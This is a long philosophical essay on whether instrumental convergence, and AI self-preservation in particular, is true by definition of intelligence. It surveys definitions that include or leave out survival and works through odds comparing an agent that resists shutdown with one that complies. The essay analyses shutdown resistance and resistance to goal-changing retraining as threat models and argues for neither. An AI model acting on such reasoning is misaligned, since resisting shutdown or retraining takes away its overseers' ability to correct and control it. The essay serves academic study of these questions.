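# Survival in the definition of intelligence, and whether it makes instrumental convergence true by definition

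## What does instrumental convergence claim, and what would make it true by definition?

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, instrumental convergence is the thesis that capable agents will tend to share certain intermediate goals whatever they ultimately want, because those goals help with almost anything. The standard example is staying in existence. A machine that proves theorems and a machine that runs a warehouse have very different goals, but neither can work toward its goal after someone switches it off. Writers who worry about advanced AI have used the thesis to argue that such systems may resist shutdown even if nobody gave them a wish to live.

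If "highly capable" means, in part, "good at staying in existence", then the sentence "highly capable agents stay in existence" is true by definition and gives no information about the world. No machine could be a counterexample, because a machine that failed to last would not count as highly capable. The question is whether instrumental convergence is true by definition in this way or is a substantive claim that might turn out to be false.

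An agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve some end, such as a person, a company or a chess program. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else the agent wants. The philosopher Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, gives the example of money, which people want for what they can buy with it. If someone saves up to visit her sister and wants the visit for its own sake, the visit is a final goal and the savings are an instrumental one.

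### Bostrom's two theses and Omohundro's drives

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed two theses that he meant to be taken together. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which says that, in principle, "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a brilliant mind could care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. The "more or less" allows for odd cases, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory for very complicated motives, or a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which combinations are logically possible, and Bostrom adds that giving a superintelligent machine a particular goal might still be hard in practice.

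Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, would make an unfamiliar mind's behavior somewhat predictable even if goals can vary that freely. He holds that certain instrumental goals would raise the chance of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The first he lists is self-preservation. An agent with a goal that concerns the future can often act on it later if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom expects such an agent to care about survival only "instrumentally to some degree", and he thinks software may care less than animals do about any particular body. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears, as long as something with the same goals continues to exist.

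Bostrom gives no figure for how wide a "wide range" of goals is. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from an online collection of explanations of AI alignment, sketches one way to get a figure. The method is to write possible goals as short computer programs, discard those too hard to compute, and call a strategy convergent if it appears to be part of the best plan for at least 90% of the remaining goals. The article describes the threshold as arbitrary, but it helps show that the claim is about what holds by default for most goals, so a few exceptions do not refute it.

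Bostrom was building on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives" unless their designers explicitly counteract them. These include drives to improve themselves, guard their goals against alteration, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. Bostrom accepted the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive", because most people in modern societies have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, yet we wouldn't say they have a drive to file one.

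Omohundro's favourite example is a chess-playing robot that resists anyone who tries to unplug it. He used it in a March 2008 talk, where he also defined intelligence. In the transcript, Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, he counts a system as intelligent if it is trying to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever the goal is and however the system works inside. This definition does not mention survival, which he instead derives from what the goal requires. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016), later put the argument as a single conditional: if the goal is to play good chess, and a machine that is off plays no chess, then the machine should try to stay on. He allows that the reasoning fails for what he calls "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, though he thinks these hardly matter for most real systems. A machine that is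 skilfully trying to turn itself off still fits his definition, so an intelligent agent that does not preserve itself is unusual in his account but not a contradiction in terms.

### A definition of intelligence that leaves survival out

The most exact definition of this kind comes from the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. They summarized what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence had in common in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." A goal-achievement definition is one that, like this, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and does not mention survival separately.

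Legg and Hutter then turned the sentence into mathematics. They picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent sends an action. The environment sends back an observation together with a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, and because reward can depend on anything at all (winning a game, solving a puzzle), this one goal can stand in for a great many others. The intelligence of an agent π, which they write as Υ(π), is then:

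$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. For each environment μ, V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ, which measures how complicated μ is. Each environment is weighted by 2 to the power of minus K(μ), so simpler environments count more. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight and adds up the results.

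Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they regard preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data as part of intelligent behaviour. This weighting does not help a specialist such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which would score very well at chess but poorly in nearly every other environment, so its total is very low. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would do better than an agent that acts at random, because almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit.

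Survival does not appear in the formula, but it can still affect the score. In some environments a wrong move permanently cuts off all further reward, which is about as close to death as this framework comes. But E also contains environments that give the whole reward to an agent that makes the fatal move at once and nothing to an agent that holds back. In those environments, the best agent makes the move. We therefore have to work out what the environments reward to know whether high intelligence in this sense brings self-preservation with it.

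Other writers include survival, or acting so as to survive, in their definition of intelligence. Such definitions are a minority. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and only a few mention survival or anything close to it.

### Truth by definition, and words that shift

"Bachelors are unmarried" is the textbook example of a sentence that is true by definition, so nobody needs to survey bachelors to check it. But the sentence doesn't help us find out whether a particular man is married, because we have to know that he is unmarried before we can call him a bachelor.

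How secure a truth of this kind is depends on the kind of definition it rests on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) separates descriptive definitions, which are meant to fit the way people already use a word, from stipulative ones, which assign a meaning without any commitment to existing use. Its example of stipulation is the invented word "raimex", for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. No discovery could then show that "Raimexes are rational" is false. A descriptive definition, however, is wrong if competent speakers apply the word to things that the definition excludes.

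A descriptive definition can also fit every actual case and still miss the meaning. "The first President of the United States" describes only George Washington, but that is not what his name means, and someone else could have held the office. Similarly, even if every capable agent that ever existed preserved itself, that would be a fact about those agents, perhaps an important one, but it would not show that survival is part of what "capable" means.

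Many definitions in philosophy and science partly report how a word is used and partly stipulate what it will mean. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called these explications. An explication keeps some central uses of a word and sets the others by stipulation, and it is judged by whether it serves its purpose. Legg and Hutter's formula is probably best understood this way. Legg and Hutter doubt that any definition of intelligence could be the objectively correct one, though they think some are clearly more precise and more general than others. So someone who prefers a definition that includes survival isn't mistaken merely because it differs from theirs.

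Logicians, however, require a stipulative definition to be conservative, which means that it should not let anyone prove a new claim that doesn't use the defined word. The claim "this machine will disable its off switch" does not contain the word "capable". If someone can prove it with the help of a new definition of "capable", then either they could have proved it without the definition, or the definition or the proof is faulty.

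What usually goes wrong is equivocation, the fallacy in which a word changes its meaning in the middle of an argument. An example close to the present topic runs as follows:

1. Capable agents preserve themselves.
2. Companies are building more and more capable agents.
3. So companies are building agents that preserve themselves.

If "capable" includes being good at surviving, the first line is true by definition, but the second is an open question, because skill at writing software or proving theorems is no evidence that a system is good at surviving. If "capable" means good at achieving goals, the second line is easy to accept, but the first needs an argument such as Omohundro's. The conclusion seems to need neither evidence nor argument only if the reader switches meanings between the lines.

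The worry is plausible, because philosophers have made a similar charge against a well-known argument in this field. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examine the argument that AI threatens human existence because superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and because any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that the first premise needs general intelligence of the kind people have, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them, while the second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If so, the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, and the conclusion does not follow. Whether the charge succeeds depends on whether a mind able to question its goals would have to drift towards better ones, which is disputed. Still, they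 are right to check whether one meaning of "intelligence" can make both premises true, and any argument that uses the word in two premises needs the same check.

### Three claims in the same words

"Capable agents preserve themselves" can express three different claims, and each answers to different evidence.

The definitional claim is that the sentence is true because of what "capable" means. If this meaning is stipulated, critics can't refute it and can only object that it is unhelpful or likely to mislead. But the claim could easily be false if it is meant to describe how people use the word. People would ordinarily call a chess program a capable player if it beat every human, even if it did nothing to keep itself running. Survival is also rare in the definitions of "intelligence" that Legg and Hutter collected, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of that word doesn't require it either.

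The decision-theoretic claim is that self-preservation follows from rational choice together with stated assumptions about an agent's goals and circumstances. Omohundro's sentence about chess is a minimal example. A critic can attack this claim by showing that the conclusion does not follow, or by accepting the derivation and denying that the assumptions fit the agents in question. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the first kind of objection to Bostrom's formulation. A resource can make success more likely across many goals without agents going after it, because agents usually have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent might see that staying switched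 on would serve one of its goals and still accept shutdown because of another.

Other disputes are about how much the derivation establishes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines the related claim about power and finds "at least an element of truth" in it, but warns that it may predict little about an agent whose final goals are unknown. The philosopher Gallow is more sceptical about survival. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which itself draws on the convergence thesis, reports his conclusion that an agent with randomly selected desires has no better than even odds of making choices that promote its survival. Even if he is wrong, the fact that philosophers argue over these odds is good evidence that they do not take the thesis to be true by definition, since nobody would calculate the odds that a bachelor is unmarried.

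The empirical claim is that the AI systems people actually build do, or will, act to avoid being shut down. Researchers can settle it only by putting systems in situations where shutdown is coming and recording what they do. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, separates this empirical argument from the argument from instrumental convergence. He expects little dispute over its starting point, that some leading systems already resist shutdown in some situations, but he thinks the existing tests fall well short of showing that future systems would do so when the stakes are catastrophic.

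The empirical and decision-theoretic claims can each hold without the other. If a developer trained every model it released to accept shutdown, the empirical claim would fail for those models. The reasoning about what most goals recommend would still stand because, as Arbital puts it, that reasoning concerns the space of possible agents, not what a particular laboratory will produce. Conversely, a system might keep running after a shutdown order because it misread its instructions, which would be a real failure to switch off but no evidence that it had worked out a reason to survive.

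## Which definitions of intelligence include survival, and in what way?

Many writers think that intelligence helps an animal survive, but far fewer make survival part of the definition. The word "adaptation" makes the two views easy to confuse. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six families of definition, one of which treats intelligence as adaptation to an environment. For a living thing, being well adapted means having a better chance of survival, but for an AI system it tends to mean coping with a wider range of tasks. So two people who both define intelligence as adaptation can still disagree about whether a highly capable program is less intelligent if it does nothing to stay switched on.

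### Survival as a number

The mathematician Frosini (2008) gives the most literal definition of this kind in *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, where a thing's intelligence equals the number of time steps for which an observer can find it, minus one. He wanted a definition that would give a number without relying on ideas as hard to define as intelligence itself, such as that of a problem. Since many writers describe intelligence as the ability to adapt to change, he measured how well a thing adapts by how long it lasts.

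His worked example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. All the cells update together at each step, according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. A cell keeps its state if exactly two neighbours are on, turns on if exactly three are, and turns off otherwise. Some patterns persist under this rule. A block of four cells doesn't change, and a five-cell pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid.

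An observer, in Frosini's sense, is a procedure that inspects the grid at each step and reports the states of the thing it is looking for and of its surroundings, or that the thing is absent. In the example, the observer finds a glider at steps 0 to 14, but by step 15 the glider has crashed into a block and been destroyed. The glider was there for 15 steps, and its intelligence is one less, 14. Something that appeared for a single step would score 0. Frosini agrees that a glider's score of 14 is not very interesting. As a more practical use, he suggests that buyers could compare commercial software agents by how long each one lasts in a standard simulated market.

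He needed the definition to prove that any sufficiently intelligent entity must be contradictory, meaning that it reacts differently on two occasions that look identical to the observer. Suppose the observer can distinguish 5 states of the entity and 4 states of its surroundings, which makes 20 combinations. An entity with an intelligence above 20 must at some point repeat a combination. If the entity and its surroundings always went on from there in the same way, the sequence would repeat forever and the entity would never disappear. So if it does eventually disappear, and its surroundings are predictable, it must at some point have reacted differently to the same combination. The proof uses only how long the entity lasts, so the theorem holds for anything that lasts long enough, whether or not it is intelligent in the ordinary sense.

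One objection is that many unintelligent things last a long time. Frosini gives the example of a man and a sequoia in a forest, where the tree will probably outlive the man by centuries. He replies that we have to choose a suitable test. Nobody would judge a chess player by her metabolism, because the threats in chess are the opponent's moves, not disease. Similarly, a fair comparison between the man and the tree needs a world whose dangers are things that people regard as problems. He suggests one where the two compete directly for survival and the man could easily destroy the tree.

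Frosini also considers a pendulum that never stops. An observer that only recorded its swings, as a camera does, would have to attribute unlimited intelligence to it. He answers that a human observer would also imagine stopping or smashing the pendulum, and in that imagined test it would not last long. He likewise argues that a tossed coin has no intelligence because it does not oppose its own destruction.

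These replies protect the definition but create a serious problem for it. To choose the test in which the man beats the tree, we already need a view about which of them is more intelligent, or at least about which difficulties call for intelligence. The lifetime then mostly reflects that view. Frosini also stretches the word "survival" so that "surviving simply means remaining a player in the game", and counts the puzzles someone solves in a competition as a length of life. He challenges critics to find a kind of intelligence that does not reduce to survival in this sense. It is hard to see how they could, since we can redescribe any success as not having failed yet. But for the same reason, survival in this sense need not involve staying in existence. A chess program that wins every game survives perfectly in the world of chess, even if it would let anybody unplug it. Resistance to destruction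 counts only in tests like the one for the coin, where there is a literal threat of destruction.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) asks whether intelligence helps a species to last, a question that would make no sense if intelligence meant a long lifetime. The paper uses the time a species lasts before extinction as its measure, because measures such as technological sophistication favour general intelligence from the start. It argues that general intelligence is wasteful in stable, predictable environments. Even if that argument is wrong, readers can understand it without sensing a contradiction, which suggests that "intelligent" and "long-lasting" ordinarily mean different things.

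Survival can also affect a score less directly. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) measures intelligence over a period of length T with a ratio:

$$\chi_T = \frac{W_{\text{causal},T}}{I_{\text{irr},T}}$$

The numerator is the goal-directed work a system does in that period, and the denominator is its irreversible costs. A system that damages its own internal structure adds to those costs, so it can't keep a high score for long. The paper presents this as a principle of self-preservation that needs no programmed wish to survive. However, a system that destroyed itself in one productive burst might still score well if T is short. A falling score also gives a system no reason to avoid damage unless something pushes it toward high scores. The paper bases that push on a conjecture that physical systems tend to maximize their throughput.

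Some people who write about AI risk have suggested building instrumental convergence into the definition of intelligence. They would call an agent intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, such as gathering energy. This is meant to avoid favouring one final goal over others. A machine that cares only about paperclips shouldn't be considered stupid for making few staples, but gathering energy would help both it and a machine that cares only about staples. If self-preservation is on the list of convergent goals, it becomes one part of what the definition measures.

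This proposal would make a version of the convergence thesis true by definition, but it can't replace the argument for the thesis, because someone first has to work out which goals are convergent, using reasoning such as Omohundro's. The proposal also has the odd result that an agent that wanted to shut down as soon as possible, and planned it brilliantly, would count as unintelligent. And some tasks that require intelligence, such as answering a single mathematical question, take only one step, so surviving beyond that step couldn't help.

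### The Survival Game

Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, start from the idea that natural selection made intelligence necessary. They imagine the members of a species entering a room one at a time to answer a critical question. Any member who answers wrongly vanishes, and the species passes once one member answers correctly. The number of members lost before the first right answer measures the effort the species needed.

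Zhan and colleagues then propose a measure called the Survival Game, which counts failures but doesn't treat them as fatal. A system attempts a task repeatedly until it succeeds, and X is the number of failures before it does. A lower average and a lower variance of X mean more intelligence at that task. They sort systems into three levels by how quickly large values of X become rare. If the probability of x failures shrinks like 1/x^α, the average is infinite when α is 2 or less, and the variance is infinite when α is 3 or less. A system is "Limited" if both are infinite, "Capable" if only the variance is, and "Autonomous" if neither is. Real tasks have a finite number of possible answers, so "infinite" here means about as large as it would be if the system tried every possibility.

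In the experiments, the researchers counted failures without having the systems try again. An AI model usually gives every possible answer a score, so they ranked the answers by score and counted each wrong answer above the right one as a failure. A language model that ranked the correct next word fifth had failed four times. By this measure, an image-recognition network came close to the Autonomous level at reading handwritten digits. Models for search, recommendation and most language tasks were at the Limited level, though the largest models were approaching Capable at coding.

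Zhan and colleagues also forecast when models would reach the Autonomous level. They found that scores improved with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. By extending this trend, they estimated that the level would need about 10^18 parameters for mathematics, law and coding, and about 10^26 for general language. They assumed that the largest model developers could train at the time had a trillion parameters and that this limit would double every 18 months, which put the two targets about 30 and 70 years away.

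AI systems became good at mathematics and coding much sooner than these dates suggest. In July 2025, only months after Zhan and colleagues made their forecasts, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Zhan and colleagues had thought that AI systems mostly imitated answers to mathematical problems without grasping the principles behind them. The forecast itself was about how highly a model ranks the exact word that a human author wrote next. A system can write a correct proof in different words, so this measure was a poor guide to when AI systems would be able to do mathematics.

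The game's name is misleading, because nothing in it has to survive. A system that always answers correctly at the first attempt gets the best possible score even if its operators delete it a minute later, while one that keeps giving wrong answers gets a very poor score even if it runs for decades. Natural selection appears only as an explanation of why intelligence exists.

### Evidence for one's own existence

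*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024) defines intelligence as "the capacity of systems to generate evidence for their own existence", or self-evidencing. The term comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel. According to *Ensoul* (2023), he applied it to explanations that get key support from the event they explain. For example, a burglar may explain a broken window, while the broken window is the main reason to believe there was a burglar.

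Friston and colleagues start from the idea that a thing is distinct from its surroundings because most of what happens outside reaches the inside only through some boundary. Cold air, for example, acts on a person's skin but not directly on her liver. Because the world keeps changing, the boundary will last only if the thing can, in effect, predict and control what happens there. They conclude that anything that lasts in this way has a generative model, which is a set of expectations about what its senses will register and what causes those sensations. These expectations need not be conscious. A human body, for instance, regulates itself in a way that amounts to expecting its core temperature to stay near 37 degrees.

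The evidence for a model is the probability that the model assigned to what happened. A related quantity, surprise, rises as this probability falls. An observation with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 carries 10 bits. For a model of a living human body, a core temperature of 37 degrees is unsurprising and one of 30 degrees is very surprising. Readings near 37 are therefore evidence that a living human body is there, and the body produces this evidence by keeping itself warm.

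A system can increase this evidence in several ways. Perception changes its beliefs to fit what it senses, as when a person notices that the evening is cold. Learning adjusts its model, as when she comes to expect cold evenings in October. Action changes the world to fit the model, as when she puts on a coat. The theory treats preferences as a kind of expectation, so wanting to be warm amounts to having a model that predicts warmth.

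Because the exact evidence is often too hard to calculate, the theory uses a quantity called free energy, which is never lower than the surprise. It equals the model's complexity minus its accuracy, so a system with low free energy predicts well without a needlessly complicated model. Under the same mathematics, a system that plans ahead favours actions that reduce uncertainty, such as switching on the light in a dark room. This is why Friston and colleagues regard curiosity as part of intelligence.

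This definition includes survival because the theory equates existing as a distinct thing with gathering evidence for a model. Surviving longer does not make something count as more intelligent. Friston and colleagues apply the idea to everything "from rocks to rockstars", and although a rock usually lasts longer than a rock star, the rock star presumably counts as more intelligent because she has a far richer model and can learn, plan and explore.

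The free energy principle also does not imply that everything tries to survive. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) describes anything that exists as "actively seeking evidence for its existence", but the wording is informal. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) distinguishes systems that only behave as if they minimize expected free energy from systems that model their own future and the effects of their actions. Only the second kind could plan to keep themselves going. The principle starts from things that already exist and derives what they must be doing, which is why *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls it almost tautological.

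Friston and colleagues give a second version of their definition, in which intelligence is the capacity to gather evidence for a model of the world one senses. The two versions may coincide for a living body, but they could differ for a machine. Preferences are expectations in this theory, so a designer could build a machine that firmly expects to be off at midnight. When the machine switched itself off, it would bring about what its model predicted. It would gather no more evidence after that, but until midnight it might model the world as well as any other machine.

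### Organisms and tools

The idea that minds depend on self-maintenance is older in biology. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making", for what they took to be the defining property of living things. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) explains that an autopoietic system continuously produces its own components through its internal processes. The enzymes in a cell drive the reactions that build the cell, including its new enzymes, whereas a car factory makes cars rather than its own parts.

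Before the word existed, Maturana (1970), in *Biology of Cognition*, had drawn on this circular arrangement to define a cognitive system as one that can act "with relevance to the maintenance of itself". He argued that a living system can move from one internal state to the next only if certain conditions hold, such as the arrival of a nutrient. Its organization therefore implies a prediction that the kind of interaction that sustained it before will recur, and the system disintegrates if the prediction fails.

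Maturana concluded that living is a process of cognition, even in organisms with no nervous system. In his view, a nervous system widens the range of things an animal can respond to but does not create cognition. *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism discussed in *From Maps to Metabolism*, partly fits this view. It contracts when disturbed but becomes less likely to do so if the disturbance recurs, which is a simple form of learning.

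Maturana was defining cognition, and a bacterium meets his definition as fully as a person does. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, similarly holds that intelligence, biologically understood, is the ability to survive, so all living things are "tautologically successful" and therefore intelligent. In his view, an AI system that is not an artificial organism has only the intelligence of its creators, as a tool does. A body alone would not change this. A robot would have intelligence of its own only if it depended on its environment as organisms do, so that events mattered to it. Bruiger thinks such a machine might be impossible to build and, if built, hard to control, since its goals might conflict with its programmers' goals.

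*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion through an argument about agency. Organisms, like hurricanes and candle flames, persist for a time by using up energy, but organisms also build and rebuild the structures that keep them alive. The paper argues that natural agency requires the drive to do this, and that true general intelligence requires agency. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) makes a related distinction for machines. A thermostat that lets the room go cold has failed at its task, but it keeps running, because its continued operation doesn't depend on the temperature. The paper does not assume that any current artificial system persists in its sense.

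Others treat self-maintenance as an engineering goal. *Mortal Computation* (2023) outlines machines that would keep their vital variables within safe limits, repair themselves and produce their own parts.

Bruiger's claim that a tool has only its makers' intelligence conflates skill with purpose. A chess program that beats its programmers finds moves that none of them would have found, so it is strange to credit them with its skill. The claim is more plausible about purpose, since the programmers wanted a machine that wins and nothing is at stake for the machine itself. But a system can be very good at reaching a goal that somebody else gave it. If we follow Bruiger and reserve "intelligent" for self-maintaining systems, every intelligent system maintains itself by definition, but the chess program no longer counts as intelligent. We would still have to find out by other means what it will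 do when someone tries to switch it off.

### Agents that can die without minding

A definition can take death seriously without making survival a mark of intelligence. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), objected that Legg and Hutter's agent is in effect immortal, because its computing takes place outside the environment. Real agents run on physical devices that the world can alter or destroy. Orseau and Ring therefore let the environment itself compute the agent. They write the value of a history up to a given moment as:

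$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here π_t is the agent's state at step t, including its program and memory. The environment ρ determines the probability of each possible state, given the history so far. The utility function u assigns each history a value between 0 and 1, and γ_t sets how much step t counts. The formula adds up the utility of all future steps, averaged over what might happen. The best agent is the starting program that scores highest on this formula among those below some maximum length.

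Their example uses the Game of Life again. An agent starts as a patch of cells, a critical part of which is its "heart". The utility is 1 at each step where the heart keeps its pattern and 0 otherwise. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart, so the best starting program keeps it intact for as many steps as possible on average, which may take sophisticated learning and planning.

Survival counts here only because the utility function, u, rewards it. Orseau and Ring mention another possible utility function, the number of live cells in the entire grid. An agent built to maximize that number might do best by breaking itself up, if this set off a large enough spread of live cells. We could also leave the rest of the formula unchanged and choose a u that gives 1 at each step once the heart has gone. The best agent would then destroy its heart as quickly as it could.

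### Four roles for survival

Frosini's definition measures intelligence by survival alone, so a highly intelligent entity must last a long time in whatever test the observer has chosen. If intelligence instead means achieving convergent goals in general, survival is only part of the measure, and an agent that is poor at preserving itself could still rank highly by being excellent at achieving all the others.

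Maturana, Bruiger and, less straightforwardly, Friston and colleagues treat survival as a condition of being an agent or a mind at all. A bacterium and a physicist both meet this condition, so it doesn't imply that a more intelligent system will be better at preserving itself or more motivated to do so. These definitions, and those that include survival in the intelligence score, are survival-inclusive, meaning that surviving, or acting so as to survive, is part of what makes something intelligent.

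Survival can also be the origin of intelligence, as in the story behind the Survival Game. But how an ability originated doesn't determine what it does now. Eyes evolved because they helped animals survive, yet an optician can test someone's sight without considering their chances of survival. Even if all natural intelligence arose through a struggle to survive, an engineer might build the same abilities into a machine that never had to.

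Finally, in Orseau and Ring's definition, survival matters only insofar as it serves the agent's goals. Their agents can die, and the best agents protect themselves if their utility function and surroundings make that worthwhile. The claim that capable agents preserve themselves is therefore true for some utility functions and false for others.

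## If capable agents survive by definition, does it follow that they resist shutdown?

Suppose we accept a survival-inclusive definition, so that lasting is part of what makes an agent capable. Someone might then reason as follows:

1. Capable agents survive.
2. So capable agents aim to survive.
3. So they aim to survive as a means to their other goals.
4. So they resist shutdown.

The definition guarantees only the first line. The third line is roughly what instrumental convergence claims, and the fourth is what people worry about when they discuss dangerous AI. Getting from the first line to the fourth takes three steps, and each can fail.

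### From lasting to trying to last

Something can last a long time without aiming to, like the sequoia that was a problem for Frosini's lifetime measure. Other things last because somebody looks after them. A bank may keep a forty-year-old payroll program running because a replacement would be expensive, although the program does nothing to prolong its own existence. If capable agents are just those that last, an AI system that its owners find too useful to delete could qualify in the same way.

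The inference that an agent that survives must also aim to survive probably feels natural because of the agents we are used to. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* points out that, until recently, the only goal-directed agents anyone knew were products of natural selection. These agents tend to protect themselves, so we easily assume that any other agent would too.

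Even in evolved creatures, behaviour that promotes survival need not come from a wish to survive. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) describes the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass. A grazing animal then eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. The fluke does not plan this. Hendrycks thinks evolution could make AI systems dangerous, but he stresses that they could behave selfishly without selfish intentions.

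The difference matters when circumstances change. A person who wants to get out of a burning building will try another exit if the first is blocked, because she has an aim and can look for new ways to achieve it. The payroll program has no such aim, so its forty years of survival give us no reason to expect it to resist deletion.

### An aim that comes with being an agent

We could close this gap by changing the definition again. Maturana built self-maintenance into his definition of cognition, and someone could go further and define a capable agent as one that aims to last. The second line would then also be true by definition.

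But this makes the third line harder to reach. If agents aim to survive simply because that is part of being an agent, they would have this aim even with no other goals, so any other goals they have don't help explain it.

Suppose a program's task is to put a library's catalogue in order. If it wants to survive only so that it can finish the catalogue, it has no reason to object when the librarians delete it afterwards, or if they replace it halfway through with a better program. But if it aims to survive because that is part of what it is, it has the same reason to object in either case that it had at the start.

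An agent can value survival both as a final goal and as a means to other goals. In a commentary on Bostrom, IEET, a think tank that studies the ethics of technology, notes that humans tend to pursue survival as a final goal but that the situation is different for an AI. Most people value living for its own sake and also need to be alive to finish their projects. For such agents the third line is true, but we know this from seeing how survival helps with their projects, not from the definition. A definition that makes survival an aim of every capable agent therefore supports the view that all capable agents share a final goal, which is a rival to instrumental convergence.

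### Surviving by giving way

An agent that wants to survive as a means to its other goals still might not resist shutdown, because resisting may not improve its chances of survival. In the usual argument, as Thorstad sets it out, agents pursue self-preservation because it is useful, and therefore avoid shutdown as a special case of self-preservation. But a patient who wants to live may agree to a general anaesthetic, because fighting off the anaesthetist would make her death more likely.

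An AI system may have several ways to survive that don't involve resisting shutdown. One is to have copies. In a passage from a 2008 paper, quoted in gentic.news' *After Survival*, Omohundro points out that a system with copies in distant places is less vulnerable to a local disaster. Another is to be useful enough that people want to keep it. A third is to shut down when asked and rely on being restarted.

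Whether compliance works better than resistance depends on the odds. Suppose the operators of two agents each try to shut their agent down five times. One agent resists, and each time it has a 0.70 chance of surviving. If it fails, the operators destroy it. The other agent complies, and each time the operators later restart it with a probability of 0.95. Otherwise it stays off for good. If the attempts are independent, the chances of still being around after all five are:

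$$0.70^5 \approx 0.17 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

So if capability means being good at surviving, the compliant agent is the more capable of the two. The claim that capable agents survive would then be a reason to expect them to comply.

If we raise the resisting agent's chance of surviving each attempt from 0.70 to 0.99, its chance of surviving all five becomes about 0.95, and it counts as more capable than the compliant agent. This changes only a fact about the world, such as how well the operators guard the off switch, and leaves the definition the same.

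Other facts could change the ranking back. For example, operators who find that an agent resists will probably try harder and more often to shut it down. If the agent has a 0.99 chance of surviving each attempt, its overall chance of survival falls below the compliant agent's 0.77 after 26 attempts.

The example also assumes that an agent survives if its operators switch it off and later restart it. If being off for a moment counts as the end, the compliant agent's chance of survival is zero. The question of what counts as survival rarely comes up for people, but it often does for software, because operators can pause a system, restore it from last week's backup, run a hundred copies or retrain it until it behaves quite differently. *The Veto Variable* leaves the case of constant retraining open, but describes it as closer to "death-and-succession" than to an interruption.

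What an agent is trying to preserve affects how we should expect it to behave. An agent that cares only that something with its goals continues to exist, like the software Bostrom described, might accept a pause or the deletion of a copy. But it might resist retraining that would change its goals, even if nobody ever switched it off. An agent that cares only about keeping its present process running might accept the retraining and resist the pause. Both agents aim to survive, so knowing that an agent has this aim isn't enough to predict which of these it would resist.

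Finally, an agent may give in even when it could resist successfully. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when he asks.

### When only the persistent ones remain

In *There is only one goal or drive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Freestone draws a conclusion about AI from the premise that anything that fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear. He admits that this premise is a tautology, and adds that, in the long run, competence is the same thing as acting in ways that lead to self-perpetuation.

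Freestone thinks that Bostrom has final and instrumental goals the wrong way round. In his view, self-perpetuation is the nearest thing living things have to a final goal, and everything else they do either serves it or dies out. His example is a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid and glows only when many such bacteria are crowded together there. The squid feeds the bacteria sugar, and their light hides the squid's outline from predators below. It would be odd to think that the bacteria survive in order to glow. Freestone expects AI to work the same way, so an AI would make paperclips only if this somehow helped it survive.

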